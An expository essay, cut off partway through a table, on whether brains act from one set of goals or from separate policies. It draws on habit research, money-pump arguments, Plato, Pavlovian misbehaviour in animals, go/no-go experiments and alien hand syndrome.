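# Whether Brains Have One Set of Goals or Many Separate Policies

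## What it would mean for a brain to have one set of goals

People usually explain what someone does by what that person wants, as in "She took the early train because she wanted to be home for dinner." This treats the person as a single agent with one set of goals, and most of economics and much of moral philosophy start from the same assumption. Many psychologists and neuroscientists doubt that brains work this way. They think a brain contains several partly independent control processes, each with its own way of choosing what the body does next, and that these processes sometimes conflict. Researchers in artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether the systems they train have a single set of goals.

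A man comes home after dark and, in an everyday slip, flips the switch for his hall lamp. He saw the bulb burn out the night before, and he has a new one in his coat pocket.

Suppose a man comes home in the dark and flips the switch by his front door, though he discovered last night that the bulb is dead. On one description, he is a single agent who wants light and, in his hurry, acts on his old belief that the switch will provide it. His goals are not at fault, and a moment's thought would correct him. On the other description, a wish for light plays no part. The front door, the dark and the feel of the wall trigger a movement he has made there thousands of times. Because that movement never depended on his beliefs about the bulb, last night's discovery does not stop it.

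Psychologists disagree about a very similar case, in which a professor walks up to an entrance that he knows builders have closed. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that he does this out of habit, because familiar sights on the way across campus trigger his usual route. Kruglanski and Szumowska instead hold that every human action serves some goal, so a leftover goal of using the old door must have been stronger than the goal of using the new one. Observing the professor more closely would not show which explanation is right.

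### Agents, goals, policies and controllers

An agent has some view of how things stand, favours some results over others, and chooses accordingly. A goal is a result that the agent favours and that its choice depends on, so the agent should stop the act if the result loses its appeal or the act no longer leads to it. A policy is a learned or innate rule that gives an action for each situation, and it need not represent any goal. For example, one part of a policy might be to reach for the light switch when the hall is dark. A controller is a process, in a brain or a model, that can select actions by its own method, such as retrieving a stored response or working out consequences.

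Anything that behaves has a policy in the broadest sense, because one could in principle write down what it does in every situation. Brains therefore have policies, and the dispute is over whether a brain's rules all serve a common set of goals or are separate, with no shared goals.

A Pavlovian controller produces preset responses, such as approach or withdrawal, to cues that predict reward or harm, whether or not the responses help. For example, a dog salivates at a bell that predicts food, even though the food arrives either way. An instrumental controller selects actions based on the results they have had or are expected to have, as when a rat presses a lever because pressing has brought food.

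Instrumental behaviour can be goal-directed or habitual. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call an action goal-directed only if the choice reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that result when it chooses. A habit is a response that past reward has reinforced and that no longer depends on the current value of its result.

Experimenters distinguish goal-directed from habitual behavior by changing the conditions after training. They can devalue the outcome, such as by making the food unpalatable, and then test whether the animal still works for it in a session that delivers no food. They can also degrade the contingency by supplying the food whether or not the animal presses. In both cases, goal-directed pressing declines and habitual pressing continues. The dead bulb is roughly like the second manipulation, because the switch no longer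 controls the light.

### Preferences, and what it costs when they do not fit together

Having one set of goals means that the goals fit together somehow, and economists and philosophers usually define this fit in terms of preferences. An agent prefers X to Y if it would take X when it could have either. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it likes X at least as well as Y and Y at least as well as Z, it likes X at least as well as Z.

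Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to violate. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and still be unable to when one of them comes with an extra hundred dollars. They aren't indifferent, because if they were, the extra money would make them prefer that career.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always chooses the available outcome with the highest number. If an agent's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, one can build a utility function by counting, for each option, how many options on the list it is at least as good as. Transitivity ensures that a better option never gets a lower count. If the options are gambles and the preferences also satisfy two further conditions, independence and continuity,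 the agent ranks the gambles by expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes of probability times utility.

The classic argument that a rational agent must have preferences like these is the money pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a corrupt dean who charges a new professor $20 each time she swaps contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in title is worth giving up $500, but she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money to her. She starts with A and swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She preferred each new contract to the one she gave up, but she now has A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. No utility function describes her preferences, since A's number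 would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's.

The usual objection is that she could foresee the loss. If she knows that the third trade will bring her back to A with less money, she will stop at C, which she prefers to A, and the pump fails. Gustafsson accepts this and changes the order of the offers. In the dean's case, she may first pay $20 to keep A. If she declines, she may swap A for B, and if she declines that, she may swap A for C. Accepting either of the first two offers ends the sequence. If she refuses all three, she keeps A and pays nothing.

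She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The offer before it is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. So the opening offer is a choice between B and paying $20 for A. If having A instead of B is worth more than $20 to her, she pays, even though she already owned A and knew the whole scheme.

This argument is about what a rational agent's preferences must be like, and it gives no evidence that people's actual preferences avoid cycles. Gustafsson's other example shows how a cycle could arise. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one to two, two to three, and three to one.

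The professor can escape this verdict by saying that "A at $20 less, when I could have kept it for free" is a different outcome from plain "A at $20 less", and that she dislikes it more. Gustafsson replies that if we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, every sequence of choices is consistent and the requirement forbids nothing. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference. The point also applies to the man in the hall. If we can simply assume that he likes flipping switches at nightfall, his slip counts as perfect planning.

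### Description, mechanism and ownership

The claim that a brain has one set of goals can mean three things, and people arguing about it often switch between them. As a claim about description, it means that one set of goals, over outcomes divided in some reasonable way, could describe what the person does. As a claim about mechanism, it means that a single process produces the behaviour. As a claim about ownership, it means that the person counts as one agent, who performs the actions.

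Even if one set of goals accurately describes a person's behavior, that doesn't show that the brain uses those goals to produce it. Wood and colleagues give the example of a driver who buckles a seatbelt every morning. The driver behaves exactly like someone who values safety and thinks about it each time, but the habit can occur without any thought of safety, conscious or unconscious. Wood and colleagues call such habits goal-aligned rather than goal-driven.

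A single mechanism, in turn, does not guarantee a single coherent set of goals. The coffee drinker uses one simple rule for every comparison, which is to take the sweeter cup if the difference is detectable and otherwise the one with less sugar, but the resulting choices go round in a circle.

Ownership is distinct from both. If asked who flipped the switch, the man in the hall will say, with some embarrassment, that he did. *Oops! I Did it Again* (Mylopoulos, 2021) describes a slip as a routine action that wrongly carries out the intention behind it, such as pouring orange juice on cereal when one meant to pour milk. The philosopher Santiago Amaya argues that slips are still intentional doings. The person reached for a carton, opened it and poured, all on purpose. Mylopoulos agrees that the intention shapes the slip, since someone who had meant to eat a spoonful of cereal would not have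 poured anything, but traces the error to stored motor routines and lapses of attention. If that is right, a person can own an action that, fully described, matches none of her present goals. The reverse also happens. When a person's pupils narrow in bright light, this serves her interest in seeing well, but nobody counts it as something she did.

### Plato's divided soul

The dispute is at least as old as Plato, who argued in *The Republic* that the soul has parts. His premise is that a thing cannot act in contrary ways at the same time, in the same part of itself and toward the same object. Where this seems to happen, more than one thing must be at work. An archer, for example, pushes the bow with one hand and pulls it with the other. A man may be thirsty but unwilling to drink. Thirst draws him to the water and something else holds him back, so Plato concludes that the two are distinct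 and calls them appetite and reason.

He then separates a third part, spirit, using the story of Leontius, who passed some corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look at them. Leontius resisted and covered his eyes, but finally ran up to the corpses with his eyes wide open, cursing his eyes for wanting the sight. He was angry at his own desire, so anger must be separate from desire. It must also be separate from reason, because small children are full of spirit long before they can reason.

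Socrates, who presents the argument in the dialogue, anticipates the objection that nobody desires mere drink, only *good* drink, because people desire everything as good. This objection is close to the modern claim that every act has a goal. If all desires aim at the good, then thirst and reason are two opinions about the same goal, and the soul need not be divided. Socrates answers that thirst in itself is only a desire for drink. The argument depends heavily on this answer, which he supports mostly by analogy with other relative terms, such as knowledge and its objects.

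Bartko raises a different difficulty, which seems serious for Plato. A person can want to drink and want not to drink at the same time, although both desires can't be satisfied. The conflict is therefore between the objects of the desires, and the soul that has them may have no parts. A buyer torn between price and quality also feels two pulls, but we do not conclude that she has two separate decision-makers. Conflict alone shows that more than one consideration is involved, but showing that there is more than one controller requires evidence that the sources of the conflict work by different methods, or that one can fail while the other survives.

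Even where they do, who owns the goals remains an open question. In *You are both one self and many selves*, the philosopher Luke Roelofs distinguishes the self as persona, which emerges from mental processes, from the self as substrate, which is whatever underlies and enables those processes. Several personas may conflict within one substrate. Plato thought a person could become unified, and described the just man as "no longer many" once he has brought the three parts of his soul into harmony.

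### The unified and the patchwork account

The unified account holds that a brain's behaviour is best explained by one set of goals served by all its parts. It allows for more than one mechanism. Planning through consequences is flexible but slow and laborious, whereas a stored response is quick but rigid, and Dolan and Dayan argue that having both is an efficient way to deal with a complex and changing world. Habits can also serve goals directly. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a proposal by Balleine and Dezfouli in which a regular tea drinker combines putting in the teabag and pouring the water into one unit, "make tea", which she selects as a whole and then carries out without further thought. On this view, the man's slip comes from a habit that serves him well, because on nearly every evening of the year he benefits from not having to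 think about the switch.

According to the patchwork account, the best explanation of behaviour is many context-dependent policies with no single set of goals behind them. Each policy took hold because it worked in some setting, and the policies need not agree. In *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman compares the brain to a representative democracy and finds "several sets of hands on the steering wheel". Marvin Minsky similarly describes the mind as a society of simple parts. But Eagleman also describes the two hemispheres as rivals with the same goals. Described this way, they are a divided mechanism that the unified account can accept.

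The two accounts lead to different predictions when a person's goals change but her routines do not. If one set of goals controls her behavior, old routines should give way once she has time to think and the disadvantages of continuing them are clear. If separate policies run independently, they should persist even when they conflict with goals she knows she has, start and stop with their cues, and fail under different conditions than planning does.

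Some of the evidence favours the patchwork account, at least on mechanism. In an experiment by Anthony Dickinson that Wood and colleagues treat as the canonical case, rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing it when they no longer valued the food. Lesions can separate this kind of habit from goal-directed behaviour. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay goal-directed even after long training, while rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum form habits early.

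Other results are harder to assign to one view. Hardwick and colleagues drilled people to press a particular key for each of several Phoenician letters, then changed the correct keys. Participants learned the new keys easily but reverted to the old ones when rushed. Defenders of separate policies can cite the reversion, while defenders of a single set of goals can reply that participants acted on the current goal whenever they had enough time.

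In the best-known human case, cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate stale popcorn even though they said they disliked it, while people with weaker habits ate less of the stale than of the fresh. In a campus meeting room with music videos, the strong-habit group also ate less of the stale. The psychologist Jan De Houwer suggested that habitual eaters valued popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues answer that they would then have reported liking it more, and that one can always invent another goal after the fact. The objection to invented goals is sound, but the point about liking is weaker, since people can value a ritual without enjoying the taste. A goal tied to cinema-going would also lapse in a meeting room, just as a habit would. A test that names the goal beforehand and then removes it would settle the question.

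Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026) come nearer to this in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*. Their participants learned to swipe left or right for gold or silver coins, and then one kind of coin lost its value. After that, a wholly goal-directed person would swipe only for the coin that still had value, while a wholly habitual person would swipe equally often for both. People clustered at these two extremes. Of 108 healthy volunteers in the main group, the researchers classed 55 as goal-directed and 53 as habitual.

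The researchers had excluded the few participants who did poorly when simply offered a choice between the coins, so the habitual group mostly knew which coin was worth having. But participants who could say which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be goal-directed, so some of the 53 may have wanted the right coin without knowing how to get it. They would have had sound goals but poor information, which is how the unified account explains the man in the hall.

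## Pavlovian responses that cost animals and people rewards

Animal experiments can make poor information a much less likely explanation than it was for the coin-swipers. Experimenters arrange for an animal to lose its food if it responds naturally to a sign of food, and they continue long enough for the animal to learn that responding loses the food.

### Animals that go after food and lose it

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shop displays, fairs and television advertisements, and fed them when they did what the display required. This worked on most of their more than 6,000 animals, which came from 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the cases where it failed. A pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and got food after every four or five. At first it ran back and forth eagerly. Over the following weeks it began to drop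 the coins on the way, root at them, toss them in the air and drop them again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat. The Brelands thought it might not be hungry enough, so they made it hungrier, but the rooting got worse. The same thing happened with pig after pig.

A raccoon that had to drop two coins into a metal box spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in and out. About a fifth of the chickens that had to peck a toy capsule off a slide dragged it into the cage and hammered it on the floor instead. The animals treated objects that led to food the way their species treat food. Pigs root, raccoons rub and wash their catch, and chickens break open seed pods. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". These are trainers' reports without control groups, but ignorance of the task doesn't easily explain the behavior,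 since the pigs had done the task properly for weeks before getting worse.

Brown and Jenkins found in 1968 that if a key lights up just before grain arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, although the grain comes whether they peck or not. In 1969 Williams and Williams changed the experiment so that pecking the lit key cancelled the grain for that trial. The birds pecked less but did not stop, so they lost grain they could have had by not pecking. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) point out in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that reward for pecking cannot explain this, because pecking never produced grain.

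In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the grain, and trials with a white key, where pecking made no difference and grain came about as often as the bird was getting it on red. The pigeons were sensitive to the penalty, but it did not stop them from pecking. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973), a peck cancelled whatever was due, which was food after one key colour and a shock after another. The birds pecked at the food colour and lost the food, and they left the shock colour alone and got the shock, so they would have done better by reversing both responses.

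Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, also measured how long each peck lasted. Short pecks appeared first under every procedure, and their frequency did not depend on the reward they earned, while the frequency of long pecks did. The researchers proposed that short pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that long pecks are learned from their results. Unlike Plato's example of the thirsty man, these results show two sources of the same movement that follow different rules.

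*Overcoming Pavlovian bias in semantic space* (Ereira, Pujol and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1986 experiment in which Hershberger put food on a motorised cart on a straight track. Whenever a cockerel chick moved, the cart moved in the same direction at twice the speed, so a chick that ran at the food drove it away. A chick one metre from the food could have reached it by walking one metre away from it, but the chicks did not learn to retreat. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the pigeon results, because the chicks may never have retreated far enough to find out that retreating worked, whereas a pigeon got grain every time it held back.

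### A model of the pigeon

Dayan and colleagues showed that a learner can work out the right action and still keep choosing the wrong one. On each trial their model pigeon either withholds (N, for "no-go") or pecks (G, for "go"). The reward *r* is 1 if grain comes and 0 if it does not. The model keeps three running averages, which all start at zero:

- *v* is the average reward on all trials, and so measures how well the lit key predicts grain.
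- *qN* is the average reward on trials when the bird withheld.
- *qG* is the average reward on trials when it pecked.

After each trial, *v* moves a fixed fraction η, the learning rate, of the way towards the reward *r*, so the new *v* is *v* + η(*r* − *v*). The average for the action the bird chose moves in the same way. Withholding always brings grain and pecking never does, so *qN* approaches 1 and *qG* approaches 0. *v* approaches the share of trials on which the bird withholds.

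A purely instrumental learner would choose by the difference between *qN* and *qG*. Dayan and colleagues add a push towards pecking that is equal to *v*, so that the better the key predicts grain, the stronger the push. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the push counts, and the learned difference gets the rest of the weight:

p(withhold) = σ( μ [ (1 − w)(qN − qG) − w v ] )

μ sets how closely choice follows the quantity in square brackets. When μ = 0, both options are equally likely. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, which is one half at x = 0 and approaches 1 as x increases.

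Once learning has settled, *qN* is 1, *qG* is 0 and *v* equals p(withhold), which we can call p. The equation becomes p = σ(μ[(1 − w) − wp]), which can be solved by trying values of p until the two sides agree. With μ = 5, setting w = 0.2 gives p = σ(4 − p), so p is about 0.95. Setting w = 0.8 gives p = σ(1 − 4p), so p is about 0.38. The table adds three other weights.

| Weight w | Learned preference for withholding, 1 − w | Push towards pecking, w × v | Share of trials withheld |
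|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 95% |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 24% |

At w = 0.8 the bird gets less grain than it would by tossing a coin, although its estimates of what each action earns are correct. Withholding brings grain, which raises *v* and strengthens the push to peck, so each success makes the next one harder. Each peck loses the bird grain and weakens the push, which is why even a bird with w = 1 withholds on about a quarter of trials. That fits the real pigeons, which pecked less under the penalty but did not stop. Choosing more decisively does not help. If μ grows without limit at w = 0.8, withholding falls towards (1 − w)/w, or 25%.

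Dayan and colleagues chose this form because it is simple, and they did not estimate *w* from any bird. The model therefore shows that a fixed push would be enough to produce the losses, but not whether pigeons have a push of this form.

### The light in the maze

In Dayan and colleagues' second example, an agent moves around an 8-by-12 grid to reach food just inside an n-shaped fence. The food's value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step needed to reach it, so the agent prefers short paths. Then a light that has previously gone with food comes on elsewhere in the grid, and the agent has a preset tendency to approach it, weighted by *w* as before.

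When *w* is small, the agent still goes to the food. When *w* is large, it heads for the light from almost anywhere. At intermediate values, the outcome depends on where it starts. Dayan and colleagues describe a kind of event horizon around the light, within which the agent will probably visit the light first. They compare this to someone on the way to work who is drawn into a bakery by a cream bun, or whose route bends towards the bakery.

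The model agent takes the fence into account when it approaches the light, but real animals may not. In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food on the far side of a bent fence. Dogs released at a distance ran around the fence and ate, but dogs released close to the food ran straight at it and failed to reach it.

Dayan and colleagues argue that the Pavlovian and instrumental controllers value the same things but differ in the actions they can use. Instrumental control can use any action that works, while Pavlovian control has a few fixed ones, mostly approach and withdrawal. Dayan and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the maze shows a contest between an agent that wants food and an agent that wants a light. Animals will learn to press a lever just to turn on a light that has been paired with food, so the light has value for instrumental learning too.

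### Pressing and not pressing for money

People have preset responses too, which researchers usually measure with a go/no-go task. "Go" means pressing a button and "no-go" means not pressing it. The correct response on each trial is either go or no-go, and it either earns money or prevents a loss, which gives four kinds of trial. If the prospect of reward encourages action and the prospect of loss discourages it, people should do well when they must press to earn money (go-to-win) or hold back to prevent a loss (no-go-to-avoid-losing), and badly when they must press to prevent a loss or hold back to earn money.

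In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (2012), Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues ran the classic version with 47 adults, who each did 240 trials. An abstract picture marked each of the four kinds of trial, and participants had to learn what each picture meant by trial and error. After the picture, a circle appeared, and they either pressed a button for the side it was on or did nothing. The correct response won £1, or avoided the loss of £1, on 80% of trials, and the wrong response did so on 20%.

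Participants learned about equally well from wins and losses. But they were better at learning to press for a win than to press to avoid a loss, and better at learning to hold back to avoid a loss than to hold back for a win. The interaction between response and stake was large (F(1,45) = 40.15, p < 0.001). Twenty-one of the 47 participants failed to reach a standard of 60% correct overall and 80% in the second half of the task on all four kinds of trial.

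Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted six learning models to the choices. The best one gave the go response a weight of Q + b + πV, where Q is the learned value of pressing, b a general tendency to press, V the expected value of the picture whatever the person does, and π the strength of the Pavlovian effect. As in the pigeon, success strengthens the bias, because when someone learns to hold back for a win, the picture comes to predict money, V rises, and pressing becomes more tempting. On go-to-avoid-losing trials, V stays negative even for someone who always presses, because a fifth of correct presses still lose money.

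Later studies found the same pattern. In *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance* (2024), participants were right on 81.1% of trials where they had to act to win a reward (go-to-win) and 65.1% of trials where they had to hold back to win one (no-go-to-win). Scholz, Waltmann and colleagues (2024), in *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, tested 93 people aged 12 to 42 and found that the bias grew with age (rank correlation 0.23). Accuracy over the whole task also rose with age, so the bias is unlikely to be just a failure of self-control that people grow out of.

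In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues, 2026), 29 people did the task after ultrasound aimed at one of two regions deep in the brain, and after a sham session in which they heard only an imitation of the sound. In the sham session, participants pressed more for cues that offered a win than for cues that threatened a loss. The coefficient was 0.689 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 0.421 to 0.966), about a third as large as the effect of whether pressing was the correct response.

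The sham data also showed that the bias has three components. The first is the push on the response itself. The second is a learning bias, in which people learn more from a reward after pressing than after holding back, and less from a punishment after holding back. The third is persistence, a tendency to repeat whatever one did with a winning cue, even when it has just failed. Ultrasound to the anterior insula weakened the learning bias, and ultrasound to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex strengthened persistence. Neither detectably changed the push on the response, though with only 29 people the study could have missed a modest change.

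These results complicate the idea that a Pavlovian controller competes with an instrumental one. A learning bias distorts the instrumental values a person learns, so some of what looks like interference from the Pavlovian controller comes from those values.

### Cues that carry over to other actions

Subjects learn about the cue and the action together in the go/no-go task, but separately in an older procedure called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. A rat first learns that a tone predicts food, which comes whatever the rat does. Separately, it learns to press a lever for food. In the test, the tone sounds while the lever is available, and the rat presses more during the tone than in silence. It has never earned anything by pressing during the tone, and it cannot learn a new connection in the test because no food comes. A cue for a shock instead suppresses pressing for food.

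This shows that a prediction can make an animal perform an action more vigorously even if the two were never trained together. It is weaker evidence of conflict than the omission experiments, though, because the extra presses usually waste only effort. The unified account could also explain the result if the tone reminds the rat of food, or makes food seem more likely, and the rat then does what has always got it food.

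Go/no-go and transfer tasks can give different results. In *Pavlovian impatience*, Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024) asked whether immediate rewards produce a stronger approach response than delayed ones. They first found the sum that each participant valued today as much as €28 in 120 days, so that the two rewards differed only in timing. Then 184 people did a go/no-go task for one reward or the other, and the prospect of the immediate reward increased approach. An earlier transfer experiment by the same group had found no effect of delay. Burghoorn and colleagues point out that the transfer task used cues irrelevant to the action and tested the action with ordinary monetary rewards, which may explain the difference.

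### How people hold back

In the pigeon model, holding back a preset response when it is wrong means lowering *w*. Some people do this well. In Guitart-Masip and colleagues' study, those who mastered all four kinds of trial had more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with stopping prepared responses, when the picture called for no response than when it called for a press.

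Scalp recordings show that when the preset response conflicts with the correct one, slow rhythmic activity of 4 to 8 cycles per second, known as theta, increases over the middle of the frontal cortex. Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, compared 37 healthy people with 36 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often perform compulsions they recognise as irrational. In both groups, theta increased with conflict, and it increased more when the conflict was stronger. The increase lasted from 400 to 650 milliseconds after the cue in the healthy group. In the patients it lasted from 424 to 800 milliseconds and overlapped with the time in which they were responding. The patients also had a stronger Pavlovian bias in the fitted model, and conflict did not significantly increase theta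 synchronisation between their frontal and motor regions. Pang and colleagues conclude that the patients detect the mismatch, but that the signal to hold back comes too late to help much.

These recordings are correlational, so theta might accompany successful control without causing it. Stimulation gives more direct evidence. In *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, a 2023 experiment that used electric shocks as punishment, applying a weak current over that region changed the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental control on trials with a threat of shock.

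Ereira and colleagues trained people for three days in each of five experiments, and the Pavlovian bias faded in only one. In that experiment, 26 participants played the role of a sheepdog and chose the word "chase" or "ignore" for each sheep, with no time pressure. By the third day the bias was gone, but overall accuracy had not improved, because participants had become better at the trials where the bias hurt and worse at those where it helped. The evidence that the training carried over to the ordinary button task was weak.

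The sheepdog game also shows that the bias does not depend on moving or keeping still. Participants made the same sort of button press to choose "chase" or "ignore", yet they still favoured "chase" when there was something to win. At least in people, then, the bias depends on what an action means, which makes it harder to think of it as a reflex.

### Two agents, or one system with a default

The process behind the pigeon's short pecks is a controller, but hardly a subagent, meaning a part of a larger system that itself has goals. An agent that pecked in order to get food would stop when pecking prevented it, but the short pecks continue. It is less clear whether they would stop if the food lost its value. Dayan and colleagues note a debate about how directly Pavlovian values reflect an animal's current needs. Even if these values do reflect current needs directly, the process responds to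 the value of food and ignores whether pecking obtains it.

One could go further and deny that there is a conflict. Dayan and Seymour (2009), in *Values and actions in aversion*, argue that evolution has given animals ready-made responses that spare them the burden of learning which action works. On this view the preset response is a sensible default, and a well-designed single system would use it until it had evidence that its actions affected the outcome.

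Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, turn this into a testable theory. They treat both controllers as predictors of reward. The Pavlovian predictor uses only the cue, while the instrumental predictor uses the cue and the action. The instrumental predictor can capture everything the Pavlovian one can and more, but with little data this flexibility leads it to fit noise. The brain should therefore weight each predictor by how probable it is given the evidence so far. If actions make little difference to reward, the Pavlovian predictor should get more weight, and the preset response should be stronger.

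They tested this online with three coloured shapes. Pressing the space bar was rewarded 75% of the time for one shape, and not pressing was rewarded 75% of the time for another. The third was a decoy, for which pressing was rewarded 50% of the time in the low-control condition and 80% in the high-control condition. They measured bias as accuracy on the shape where pressing was better minus accuracy on the shape where not pressing was better. The bias was larger under low control, both when different people got the two conditions (185 people analysed) and when the same people got both (129 people). The effects were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. If more frequent rewards for pressing had made people press more in general, the bias would have been larger under high control. A model whose weight changed with experience also fitted the choices better than one with a fixed weight,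 and the bias declined over the trials, as the theory predicts.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, make a similar argument about fear. In their simulations, an agent explores a grid with painful squares while a separate fear system biases it towards withdrawal. A large fixed bias keeps the agent safe but slow, and a very large one stops it pursuing the goal. A bias that is strong while outcomes are surprising and fades as they become predictable is almost as safe as the best fixed bias and much quicker. In a virtual-reality test, 28 people had to touch or pull back from jellyfish to avoid a painful shock. The direct measures of choice and reaction time gave no significant result, but the model with a flexible bias fitted best. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a single instrumental system more sensitive to punishment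 might behave similarly.

The default theory explains people's behavior in short experiments well, but the animals' behavior much less well. With enough data, the risk of fitting noise disappears, so Dorfman and Gershman's instrumental predictor should always end up controlling behavior. But the Brelands' pigs got worse over weeks in which delivering the coins always earned food. Dorfman and Gershman leave the pigeons' pecking as an open problem for the theory.

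Dayan and colleagues explain the late decline differently. Early in training, an animal that plans by looking ahead would see that the preset response loses it rewards, and could discount that response. After long training, stored habits take over, and habits don't represent the outcomes that would show this loss. If this is right, brain lesions that keep an animal goal-directed should also protect it from instinctive drift. Dayan and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it.

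The evidence so far favours separate mechanisms over separate goals. Besides the two kinds of peck, there is some anatomical separation. *Neural signatures of arbitration* (2021) links the ventral striatum somewhat more closely with Pavlovian learning and the dorsal striatum with instrumental learning. The unified account is compatible with all this if the controllers share their values, and in some mathematical models conflict between controllers is even optimal. But the account must then explain whose goals the pecking serves. Pecking served the pigeon's ancestors, for whom a sign of grain was nearly always worth approaching, though it does not help a hungry pigeon when pecking the key cancels its food. The patchwork account uses "policy" to mean a rule like this, which was fixed by past success and does not change with the present result.

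### What the tasks leave out

Go/no-go tasks put the preset response in conflict with the correct one on half of the trials, because the two can only be told apart when they differ. The tasks therefore cannot show how often the two conflict in ordinary life. Guitart-Masip and colleagues think the Pavlovian and instrumental controllers generally favour the same choice, which makes learning fast.

The tasks also do not measure individuals well. Saeedpour, Hossein and colleagues (2023), in *Interindividual differences in Pavlovian influence on learning are consistent*, tested 114 people twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.40 for a simple measure of the bias and 0.25 for the strength estimated from a learning model. Psychologists usually expect 0.70 from a questionnaire. An earlier study of adolescents and young adults found no stability after six months and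 a correlation of about 0.15 after eighteen months. A single score is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will have trouble resisting a drink. *Action versus valence in decision making*, a 2014 review, listed as an open question whether people who show the bias in this task also show it in others.

Everyday temptation also differs from the experiment on immediate rewards. A person who breaks a diet has usually known for years what eating cake does and has time to think, whereas participants had 600 milliseconds to respond to a picture whose meaning they were still learning. Dayan and colleagues suggest that Pavlovian approach explains some short-sighted choices, but they do not claim it explains all of them, since people also overvalue the near future in purely verbal problems, where there is nothing to approach.

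Of the real difficulties studied in the laboratory, obsessive-compulsive disorder has the closest evidence, but the gap is still wide. Pang and colleagues found that patients had a stronger Pavlovian bias in a task where they pressed buttons for points, which does not show that the bias keeps someone washing their hands. They suggest targeting the link between frontal and motor regions in treatment. A trial that strengthened that link and then measured how often patients washed their hands would be a much better test of whether the bias contributes to the washing.

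## Brain damage that separates action from intention

The pigeons could not report whether they meant to peck, and the go/no-go experiments did not measure whether people felt they had intended to press. Neurologists ask patients about intention directly. After some kinds of brain damage, patients reach for things, grip them or take off their clothes with one hand, and say they did not mean to or were trying to stop. After other kinds, patients pick up and use whatever is in front of them, and say they wanted to.

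### Alien hand syndrome

In 1908 the German neurologist Kurt Goldstein described a woman whose left hand had grabbed her by the throat, and she had struggled to pull it away. According to *57-year-old Female with Unusual Left-arm Movements*, she said the hand had a "will of its own". An autopsy later revealed strokes in the right half of her brain and in the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Neurologists now call it alien hand syndrome when a limb, usually an arm, makes purposeful-looking movements that the patient did not intend. Many patients still know that the limb is theirs, so some researchers prefer the term "anarchic hand".

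*Alien Hand Syndrome* (Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky, 2010) describes a 75-year-old man, WH, who probably had corticobasal degeneration, a progressive brain disease that resembles Parkinson's. He could not let go of the stair rail, and he could no longer serve at table tennis because his left hand kept hold of the ball. Later the hand began to grab his face. When he tried to pull it off with his right hand, the grip tightened and he got scratched. Yet he could still move the hand on purpose if he concentrated hard.

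In other patients the two hands work against each other. One 37-year-old man with damage to the corpus callosum would put down a plate or some money with his right hand, and his left hand would take it back. He dealt with this by wrestling with his left hand or sitting on it. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) collects his case and others from case reports published between 2010 and 2025, and sorts them into three forms by symptoms and site of damage, plus mixtures.

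| Form | Typical movements | Usual site of damage | Entries in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Grasping nearby objects, with trouble letting go | Inner surface of the frontal lobe | 12 |
| Callosal | One hand undoes or blocks what the other is doing | Corpus callosum | 24 |
| Posterior | Arm floats upward or fingers writhe, often with loss of feeling | Parietal or occipital cortex, or thalamus | 31 |
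| Mixed | Features of more than one form | Varies | 5 |

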